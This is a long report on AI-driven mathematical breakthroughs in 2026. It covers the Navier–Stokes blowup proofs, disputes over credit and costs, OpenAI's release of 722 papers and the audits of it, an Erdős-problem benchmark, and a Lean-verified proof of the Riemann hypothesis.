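The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* is statement C, and statement D follows from it. The fluid starts at rest. A smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a limited time, sets it moving, and the fluid outside a fixed region never moves. The total kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit, but the top speed grows without bound as time t approaches 1. Any other smooth flow with the same start, the same force and bounded energy must match this one until t = 1, so no such flow can continue past that time. The theorem covers every positive viscosity. codeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a copy of the notes to OpenAI's Lean files, lists C and D as the statements Lean checked.

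C allows a force f but requires it to be smooth. Without that requirement, any flow, even one that blows up, would be a solution, because we could calculate the f that makes it satisfy the first equation. An f found this way normally becomes infinite along with the flow. The difficulty is to find a flow in which the separate terms of the equation become infinite but cancel so that what remains is smooth.

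Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that some experts still saw the force as a loophole. Fefferman, who wrote the rules, apparently did not. He told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Three days after the announcement, the Clay Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled", as quoted by Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

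### How the vortex outruns viscosity

OpenAI's flow is a spinning column. Fluid spirals in towards the axis, speeds up like a skater pulling in her arms, and escapes along the axis in both directions. Without friction, radius times rotational speed stays constant, so halving the radius doubles the speed. Viscosity counteracts this speed-up by carrying rotation outwards.

Write τ = 1 − t for the time left before the singularity. The column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), while its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Here h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Multiplying these together gives the energy:

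```
volume ≈ radius² × height ≈ τ^(3/2 − h)
energy ≈ volume × speed²  ≈ τ^(1/2 − 3h)
```

The power of τ in the second line is positive, so the energy in the column falls to zero even as the speed becomes infinite. For example, with h = 0.005, cutting the remaining time by a factor of 10,000 makes the column 100 times thinner and about 95 times shorter. The speed rises about 105-fold, and the energy falls by a factor of about 87. The time viscosity needs to act across the column is proportional to the square of the radius, and therefore to τ, so it shrinks at the same rate as the remaining time and viscosity never overtakes the collapse.

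The tiny h matters because Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák had proved that an unforced flow can't blow up while the cube of its speed, added up over all of space, stays bounded. In the column that total grows like τ^(−4h), so it would be constant if h were zero but becomes infinite for any positive h.

The column also has to join a calmer flow outside it, and in the ring between the two the equation does not balance. An external force would have to become infinite to make up the difference, so OpenAI's proof fills the ring with rapid ripples instead. Ripples can have an average velocity of zero and still carry momentum steadily in one direction, because the momentum they carry depends on products of velocities. Similarly, a cosine averages 0 over a full cycle, but its square averages 1/2. If fluid moving outwards always spins slightly faster than average, and fluid moving inwards slightly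 slower, there is a net outward flow of spin. Two families of ripples, with different mixtures of rotational and axial momentum, together supply the push needed to balance the equation. An exponentially small external force starts each ripple, the vortex amplifies it, and viscosity eventually damps it out.

This cancels the worst of the imbalance and leaves smaller errors, which the proof reduces in repeated rounds of correction. Each round gains so little that, with h = 0.005, it takes 2,000 of them to improve the error by one full power of τ. But the rounds can continue forever, and the error left after all of them shrinks near the singular point faster than any power of τ, as e^(−1/τ) does. This remaining error is smooth, so it can serve as the external force.

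Mathematicians began to rework the proof within weeks. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote the construction of the vortex to make it more readable and added a new model that makes the inner core easier to understand. They left the ripples to a second paper. They called OpenAI's work a major advance and claimed no original contribution. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studies flows of this shape when the force is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. The function e^(−1/τ) is not analytic at τ = 0, because all its derivatives vanish there although the function is not zero for τ > 0.

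*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) raises a different worry, that the prose proof accompanying an AI-written formalisation may be wrong even if Lean accepts the formalisation. The theorem would still hold, because Lean checked it. But people learn the method from the prose, so a mismatch between the prose and the formalisation would matter to anyone who wanted to reuse the method.

### The unforced result in November

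*The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) pointed out that statements A and B were still open after September, and proposed one way to attack them. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no external force, both in infinite space and in a periodic box. This refutes A and B, and also proves C and D again, since zero is a smooth force.

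*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy as one of the expected ones. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution lies close by. Similarly, checking that 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more than 2 proves that 2 has a square root between 1.41 and 1.42, without giving its exact value. OpenAI's September proof instead constructs its flow by analysis on paper.

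The pair's paper runs to 79 pages and the Lean files to about 600,000 lines, according to Faisal. The Lean proof starts from the computer's approximate solution. As of 21 November, the two had not yet released the data for that solution, but they had released a digital fingerprint that would let others confirm later that nobody had altered it. Tao found the general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work before it was a properly written proof.

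On the same day the pair and a third mathematician, Matei Coiculescu, posted a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. That made five closely related results in eleven weeks:

| Posted in 2026 | By | Equations | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Euler | none |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | smooth |
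| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | none |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | none |

### From a problem statement to a proof in 88 hours

Most of what anyone outside OpenAI knows about the September run comes from the company's announcement, since its papers describe no method.

OpenAI's staff first split the work themselves, giving statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so that some looked for a proof and others for a breakdown. A company with enough agents can routinely try the unpopular direction, which few people had done with the unit distance conjecture. The staff also set easier problems, including the unforced Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. OpenAI has not explained how the agents within a group divided a problem among themselves.

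Groups of agents then worked in parallel. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own group. When the Euler proof arrived, the staff decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution to work from. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that succeeded, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, received this kind of guidance. The staff also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

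According to OpenAI, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word) and sent 2.7 million messages. On average, an agent wrote about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, between messages. This looks more like thousands of people working alone and occasionally comparing notes than like a continuous discussion.

Criticism between agents is the least documented step of OpenAI's run. The agents probably tested one another's arguments, because other teams that run large groups of agents, often called swarms, build this in. Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, had a fresh agent review every result in their experiments with commercially available agents. A fresh agent sees the argument but not the reasoning that led its author to it, so it may be more likely to notice a gap. Gusev and Bernal Neira also summarise an Anthropic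 run from August, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, in which the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. Reviewers then targeted specific gaps. OpenAI's run may have worked similarly, but the company's account doesn't say so.

After the agents had their proof, GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, translated it into Lean and formally verified it in another 17 hours. The agents could run code, so they may also have used Lean during the search to test individual steps, but that is a guess.

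The last step was to assemble the paper from the roughly 100 billion words the agents had written. The paper has 166 pages, which at 500 words a page is about one word for every million written. The title page lists only "OPENAI" as the author, and OpenAI has not said who or what selected the text or how much its staff edited it.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) confirmed that the company had tried all six open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. It solved only Navier–Stokes. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. The company used about 300 billion tokens in total, more than half of them on the other problems. But it moved agents off those problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the run is weak evidence of how hard they were for the model.

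### The dispute over credit

Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who hardly used AI, came up with the idea of attacking these equations with a force. Most specialists relied on computer simulations, an approach that became popular after Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found signs of blowup for the Euler equations in a cylinder in 2013. In his 2021 dissertation, supervised by Córdoba in Madrid, Martínez-Zoroa instead built a singularity without computers, using an infinite sequence of layers. Tao (2026) explained in a post on 8 September that each layer is a small, rapidly varying correction to the flow. The slower flow already in place amplifies the layer exponentially until the layer dominates, and then the next one begins. By 2023 Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba had used this method to prove blowup for the Euler equations, but only with a rough force.

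Alpöge and Buckmaster set out to make the force smooth, with a great deal of help from Claude and Codex. They succeeded for the Euler equations in mid-August and credited the basic idea to the two Spaniards. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, and Fefferman called the pair the heroes of the story.

It is harder to tell how much OpenAI drew on their work. Quanta Magazine reported that both AI-assisted teams had relied heavily on it. The historical introduction to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't mention them, though OpenAI cites them in its Euler paper. The Navier–Stokes proof resembles theirs in using an external force and in having a slow flow amplify small, fast waves. But in their method the waves take over and produce the blowup, whereas OpenAI's column blows up on a schedule fixed in advance and the ripples only repair the balance around it. OpenAI's overall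 strategy probably owes more to them than its detailed construction does. Since the agents could read the literature, the omission isn't evidence that the agents worked out the strategy independently.

The second dispute was about how the run began. OpenAI said it started the run after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. News reports described a race with Anthropic, where Alpöge works, but he and Buckmaster called their project a personal collaboration that involved neither of their employers. Buckmaster posted their results just before midnight on 7 September, earlier than planned, because OpenAI had heard about them. OpenAI announced its own result about 12 hours later.

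Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. According to The Pioneer, Buckmaster asked the company whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he said he got no answer about training. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It also said that the proofs differ significantly, acknowledged the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, and said it had offered them a joint announcement. Gusev and Bernal Neira decided that they could not settle who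 did what, and nothing made public since then has settled it.

The undisputed part of the story may matter more to other mathematicians. A company started a search merely because it heard a rumour of somebody else's progress, and the search finished within days. A researcher who mentions a promising result to a colleague now has to consider that a competitor might finish the work before the paper is ready. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asked whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries at all. Researchers who avoid the tools for safety give up a lot, given how much the tools helped Alpöge and Buckmaster. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects to the company's name on the title page because it hides who supplied the strategy and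 what the agents did themselves, which is information that careers in mathematics depend on.

### A budget no department has

OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", Axios reported. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. OpenAI presumably paid less than a customer would, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that its computing cost was near $1 million. A mathematics department could not normally spend even $1 million on a single problem with no assurance of an answer. Buckmaster has said that he pays for his group's AI tools out of his research funds. The model was also not for sale, so money alone would not have been enough.

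Smaller budgets can still produce a lot of mathematics. Anthropic's August run produced about 31 million tokens of it, which would cost around $1,550 at the price Willison used, although that model was unreleased too. The Purdue pair gave ordinary commercial agents a topic but no ideas, and within weeks had more research notes and draft papers than they could review in months. The gap in resources is therefore widest for famous problems, where success may take thousands of agents and most attempts fail. A company can accept those odds because one success brings a great deal of publicity, while a university would have to explain the failures to whoever funded them.

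This supports Saunders's argument more strongly than the two refuted conjectures did. Those results left people with new questions to work on. OpenAI's September result also left a question, arguably the one specialists cared about most, but an AI-assisted pair answered it ten weeks later. One of the pair was a university professor, so the profession was not excluded, but his co-author worked at an AI company. Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years on the approach, told Quanta Magazine that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves", though he was happy for Buckmaster.

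The race also meant that papers came out before they were polished. Buckmaster had wanted to make the August proofs readable before anyone saw them, but ended up apologising for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". In November he and Alpöge posted another unpolished paper, on Navier–Stokes, because "after last time, we couldn't risk waiting," as he wrote.

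## The October release of 722 papers

On 6 October, a month after the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. The same internal model had produced them, using far less computing for each result. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that anyone can pay for. Duminil-Copin said this release had annihilated his field, and most of the hundreds of open problems in Saunders's article come from it.

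OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the model's training to 28 August, four days before the Navier–Stokes run began. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, a pace that surprised OpenAI's mathematicians.

### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI put the papers in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It sorted them into 372 groups, one for each problem and its variants. OpenAI also released Lean files for many of the proofs, estimates of the computing used, the number of problems attempted, and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten of the results.

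Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that the results usually came from a single prompt to a single agent this time, rather than from a swarm of agents. At least one of the most important results came from a different and presumably more expensive method.

OpenAI did not release the model, so nobody outside the company could rerun an attempt or try a similar problem. It also withheld almost all of the prompts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. The same ten came with reasoning summaries, which OpenAI called "reasoning traces". Leech et al. objected to that name because the summaries are heavily compressed.

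According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose them. Any success rate depends on that choice, because the same model would solve a larger share of forgotten questions than of famous ones.

### The audit of 10 October

Leech and his colleagues published their audit four days after the release. The audit gives most of the figures below as percentages, and I rounded only to get whole numbers of problems in the last column.

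| | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a reported result | 9% of those posed | 372 |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 | about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of the 372 | about 100 |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% of the 372 | about 156 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 21% of the 372 | 78 |

OpenAI claimed full solutions to only about 234 of the 372 problems, though a reader of Saunders's article could easily take them all as solved. Those 234 are roughly 6% of the problems OpenAI posed. About 37 other results are presumably improved bounds and other partial progress, since they are neither full solutions nor special cases.

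At most 156 of the full solutions can have a complete Lean proof, and the real number is lower if some of the Lean proofs cover special cases. At least a third of the full solutions therefore depended on ordinary prose that somebody had to read. Counting only the computer-checked ones brings the success rate down to 4% at most. (By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.)

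OpenAI warned in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). It withdrew three papers for errors less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider that normal for frontier mathematics, and 17 faulty proofs in 722 papers is not many. But these errors were found within four days, when hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers closely, so 17 is better read as a minimum.

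The share of counterexamples is the most surprising figure in the audit. The big results of May and July were both counterexamples, and Gowers had been relieved that the first, on unit distances, was not a proof. In October, nearly four out of five results were something else, mostly proofs of general statements. Whatever had made counterexamples easier for machines, it stopped limiting them to such results in less than five months.

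### What the problems were like

Fortnow, a complexity theorist, picked out 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics and 26 in logic, probability and other areas. One paper on his list is about the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a given target. Trying every selection takes about 2^n steps, a method from 1974 takes about 2^(0.5n), and the new method takes about 2^(0.49n). For 100 numbers, the new method halves the work of the 1974 method, ignoring constant factors. Specialists care about such a gain because it breaks a barrier, but other people would not notice it.

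Another paper is about how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. An equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 shows that two colours are not enough, and a pattern of hexagons shows that seven are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four. The October paper rules out five, so the answer must be six or seven.

A 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function is at the other end of the range. The points where this function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood ones, these zeros all lie in the vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge of the strip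 that gets thinner higher up. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Because they are symmetrical about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

This means that the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most about x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and the new limit on the error is roughly 10^21, or about 5% of them. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, the limit would be roughly 10^12. The October theorem was therefore far weaker than the hypothesis, but nobody had previously proved a limit of x raised to any power below 1.

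The theorem also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on, much as the zeta function is used to study all primes. Many results that depended on unproved assumptions about these functions no longer need those assumptions. The Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the zeta function. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to TechSpot. This is also the result that did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so three hours is probably a poor estimate of the computing it required. A proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later.

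Hilbert's tenth problem is difficult in a different way. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and since 1970 mathematicians have known that none exists. The same question about fractions stayed open. The equation y² = x³ − 2, for example, has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5 and the fractional solution x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Other equations, such as 2x = 1, have solutions only in fractions, so the answer for whole numbers doesn't settle the question for fractions.

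There was an obvious plan for ruling out a procedure for fractions too. Suppose an equation containing a number t could be solved in fractions exactly when t is a whole number. Adding a copy of it for each unknown would force all the unknowns to be whole numbers. A procedure for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. But nobody could find such an equation, and the October proof doesn't use one. The proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either paper would leave a gap in the proof, even if all 62 pages were correct.

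### Tao's complaints about the evidence

Terence Tao had been asking for better evidence than announcements. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he said that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise his four complaints:

1. Companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
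2. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what the computing cost.
3. Skilled mathematicians may have steered the model through prompts that nobody else has seen.
4. Part of a solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.

The ten results that OpenAI published in August are a good example of the first two. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison took this as the cost of each solution, although OpenAI's wording suggests the total for all ten. He also pointed out that there was no news of how many problems the company had spent money on without solving them.

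The October release did better because it gave the number of problems posed and an average cost, though not the cost of the failures. Sending a single prompt to a single agent also leaves staff less room to steer than they had in the Navier–Stokes run, when they repeatedly moved agents and rewrote prompts. But only ten prompts are public, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the rest. The fourth complaint is the hardest to answer for any open problem, because a proof can be new as a whole and still consist mostly of known pieces.

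### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models. He and Bloom designed their benchmark to answer Tao's complaints. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems then open, before anyone knew which ones a machine could solve. He picked those he thought the most difficult and interesting, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

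Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It worked without human help or internet access, but had a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A separate program then checked that the proof was complete and that the model had not altered the statement.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded that AI breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon".

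In the same run, Astra also solved a third problem, Erdős problem 1, but at $405 the solution was over budget and did not count. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. For example, the 16 selections from {1, 2, 4, 8} give each sum from 0 to 15 exactly once. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has 16 different sums, and its largest member is only 7. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be when the set has n members, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

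The formal proof doesn't show how large n has to be. Bloom found the argument easier to understand after restating it in terms of lattices, and posted a sketch of his version.

Problem 74, one of the two that counted, was much easier for the model. It concerns graphs, which are collections of points joined by lines. Suppose that, for any n points of a graph, deleting a few lines makes it possible to colour the points with two colours so that no remaining line joins points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with n. Astra proved, with an elementary argument, that three colours are always enough if that number grows slowly enough. It solved the problem again in every further attempt, once for $47.

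Those further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings, brought the total solved to 5 of the 68 problems. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it solved at least once, and in none of its 172 attempts on 56 of the others. So the 3% reflects a few problems that a given model can solve and a majority that it can't, rather than a small chance of solving any problem on each try. Much of the money goes on finding out which problems the model can solve.

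The benchmark probably understates what the models can do, because they have to write their proofs in Lean. The unit distance proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model could find a correct argument and still exhaust its budget before formalising it.

The 3% is also out of date as a measure of AI in general. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. A quarter of Bloom's hardest and most interesting problems had been solved in about two months, many of them in OpenAI's October release. In August he had estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of that calibre.

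### How a low success rate produces a large total

The two sets of figures are closer than they look. A model that solves 6% of its problems will solve about 240 out of 4,000. A mathematician with the same success rate would solve very few in a career, because each failure might take a year. A company's failed attempts use some computing time, but it can run thousands of attempts at once. A 6% success rate is therefore consistent with the claim in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) that AI systems are "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems".

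The rate depends heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues noted that the October rate, 9% if partial results count, was well below the 45% they took from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The gap is most likely due to a different list of problems. The effect of problem choice is clearer in First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. In October it gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved, with proofs of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, and ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model, answered nine. Thirty experts graded the answers, so the systems did not have to write anything in Lean.

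| Test | Success rate | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ten research problems with short proofs, Astra | 70% | about $5 |
| The same ten problems, ProofCouncil | 90% | about $210 |
| 68 selected Erdős problems, Astra | 3% | about $10,000 |
| OpenAI's 4,000 problems, internal model | 6% | perhaps $1,700 to $17,000 |

The last row is a rough estimate, based on a guess by Leech and colleagues that each October result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If all 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Failures may well have cost more than successes, since an agent can stop once it has a proof. In the Erdős benchmark, nearly all of Astra's failures ran until the budget was spent.

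Even $10,000 is cheap for solving an important open problem, and less than a year's stipend for a doctoral student in Britain or the United States. But $20,000 won't necessarily solve two. Epoch AI's attempts with Astra cost more than $220,000 in total and produced five solutions, or about $44,000 per solution. Spending more on the same model brings diminishing returns, and a better model does more to make new problems solvable.

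It matters to Saunders's argument which problems the model succeeded on. Tao had warned in April that AI was good at finding the easy problems in a long list. If the October results were only the easiest 6%, most areas of research would have lost little, but one figure in the audit suggests they were not. The release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, twice the rate for the release as a whole. The ranking may be poor, importance is not the same as difficulty, and OpenAI may have tried harder on famous problems. Still, such a high rate would be surprising if the model had solved only questions that nobody cared about.

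The 6% average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed across areas. They could be spread evenly, or the model could have settled most of the central questions in one specialty and none in another. A specialist whose main problem was among the 234 successes would not be reassured by the model's lack of success on the other 3,766.

### The 2,600 problems of Thanksgiving weekend

The latest total is much larger, and it came from people outside the big companies. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* appeared on 1 December, too late for Saunders's original article. It describes a group of people who used their own AI subscriptions to work on open problems over the Thanksgiving weekend. The article opens with one of them, an 18-year-old engineering student in France.

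Like OpenAI's number, this one means little without the list of problems, the number of failures and the method of checking. Bloom's website had only 652 unsolved Erdős problems in September, so at least three quarters of the problems must have come from somewhere else. Large supplies of minor conjectures exist. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a set of 492 that software had extracted from an encyclopedia of number sequences and translated into Lean, and they call its mathematical significance uncertain.

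Nobody can have read 2,600 proofs carefully in a weekend, so either software checked them or most were still unchecked when the story appeared. If they passed Lean, the total is impressive even if many of the problems were minor, because it would mean that students with ordinary chatbot subscriptions can now solve whole lists of open problems. A supervisor choosing a doctoral student's first problem would then have to check whether a chatbot had recently solved it.

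## The Riemann hypothesis, and proofs too long to read

On 20 November 2026, about six weeks after the October release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Within a day, experts in Lean were sure it was correct. But nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

### What the hypothesis says about counting primes

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, ln t is about 13.8, so about one number in 14 is prime. Adding up 1/ln t (strictly, integrating it) up to x gives a smooth estimate of the number of primes up to x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

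The Riemann hypothesis limits this error for every x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, then from x = 2,657 onwards

```
error < √x × ln x / 8π
```

For one million, the limit is 1,000 × 13.8 / 25.1, or about 550, and the actual error is well inside it.

The error depends on the zeros of the zeta function, which, according to the hypothesis, all lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and the wave's height grows roughly like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. Any zero to the left of the line has a mirror image on the right that makes a bigger wave, so the error is smallest if every zero lies on the line.

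Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis. According to Pagel, computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. But numerical evidence about primes can mislead. The smooth estimate is too high at every large x where anyone has counted the primes, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often.

### From a failed attempt in August to a proof in November

In the summer, Anthropic had already asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but as a by-product it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic published this result in August. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, saw no way to get from the new bound to a proof of the hypothesis. He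 may well have been right, because the November proof works by showing that no zeros lie to the right of the line, rather than by counting those on it.

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises the note's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the direction, combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and Claude did most of the later work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

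A prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He released only the Lean code, which has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and no comments. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it. In April, *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) described a "nuclear scenario" in which a company produces a 2,000,000-line Lean proof of the hypothesis. The actual proof was more than eight times as long and came about five months earlier than Bessis had imagined.

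The announcement also came one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reported that Alpöge admitted the timing was terrible but denied any commercial motive. Suspicion about the timing was understandable, but it had no bearing on whether the proof was correct, because anyone with a large enough computer could check that.

### How the argument works

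The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for equations over finite number systems, such as the remainders after division by 101. In that setting, the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of solutions can be from its expected value. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that vanishes many times at every solution, as (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with repetition, so if it vanishes 20 times at each solution, there are at most 50 solutions.

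This repetition, called multiplicity, has no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. Mathematicians detect it by differentiating the polynomial, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a suggestion Alpöge considered decisive. A theta lift takes a highly symmetrical function attached to one group of symmetries and produces another function attached to a different group. Each lift stands in for one more repetition. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is one million.

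*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three parts. The first is an upper limit on certain sums over primes, and the simplest sum of this kind is

```
G(y) = Σ ln p × (y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y
```

where n runs over the prime powers up to y, p is the prime that n is a power of, and γ is about 0.577. At y = 10 the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. They contribute 9.11, and the smooth terms take away 7.25, which leaves 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of the number ln 2π, which is 1.84.

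A zero with real part 0.6 would instead make G(y) swing above and below that number by amounts that grow like y^0.6. The proof takes positive combinations of such sums and shows that they stay below a limit slightly larger than √y, such as y^0.509, throughout stretches from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. The second part uses these limits to rule out the zero, because its upward swings would eventually exceed them. An upper limit is enough because the swings go both ways. This leaves no zeros to the right of the centre line, and the third part uses symmetry to rule out zeros to the left.

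The second and third parts use techniques that specialists know well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the upper limit, which uses much of modern number theory, including Galois representations and Iwasawa theory. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

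### What the checkers established

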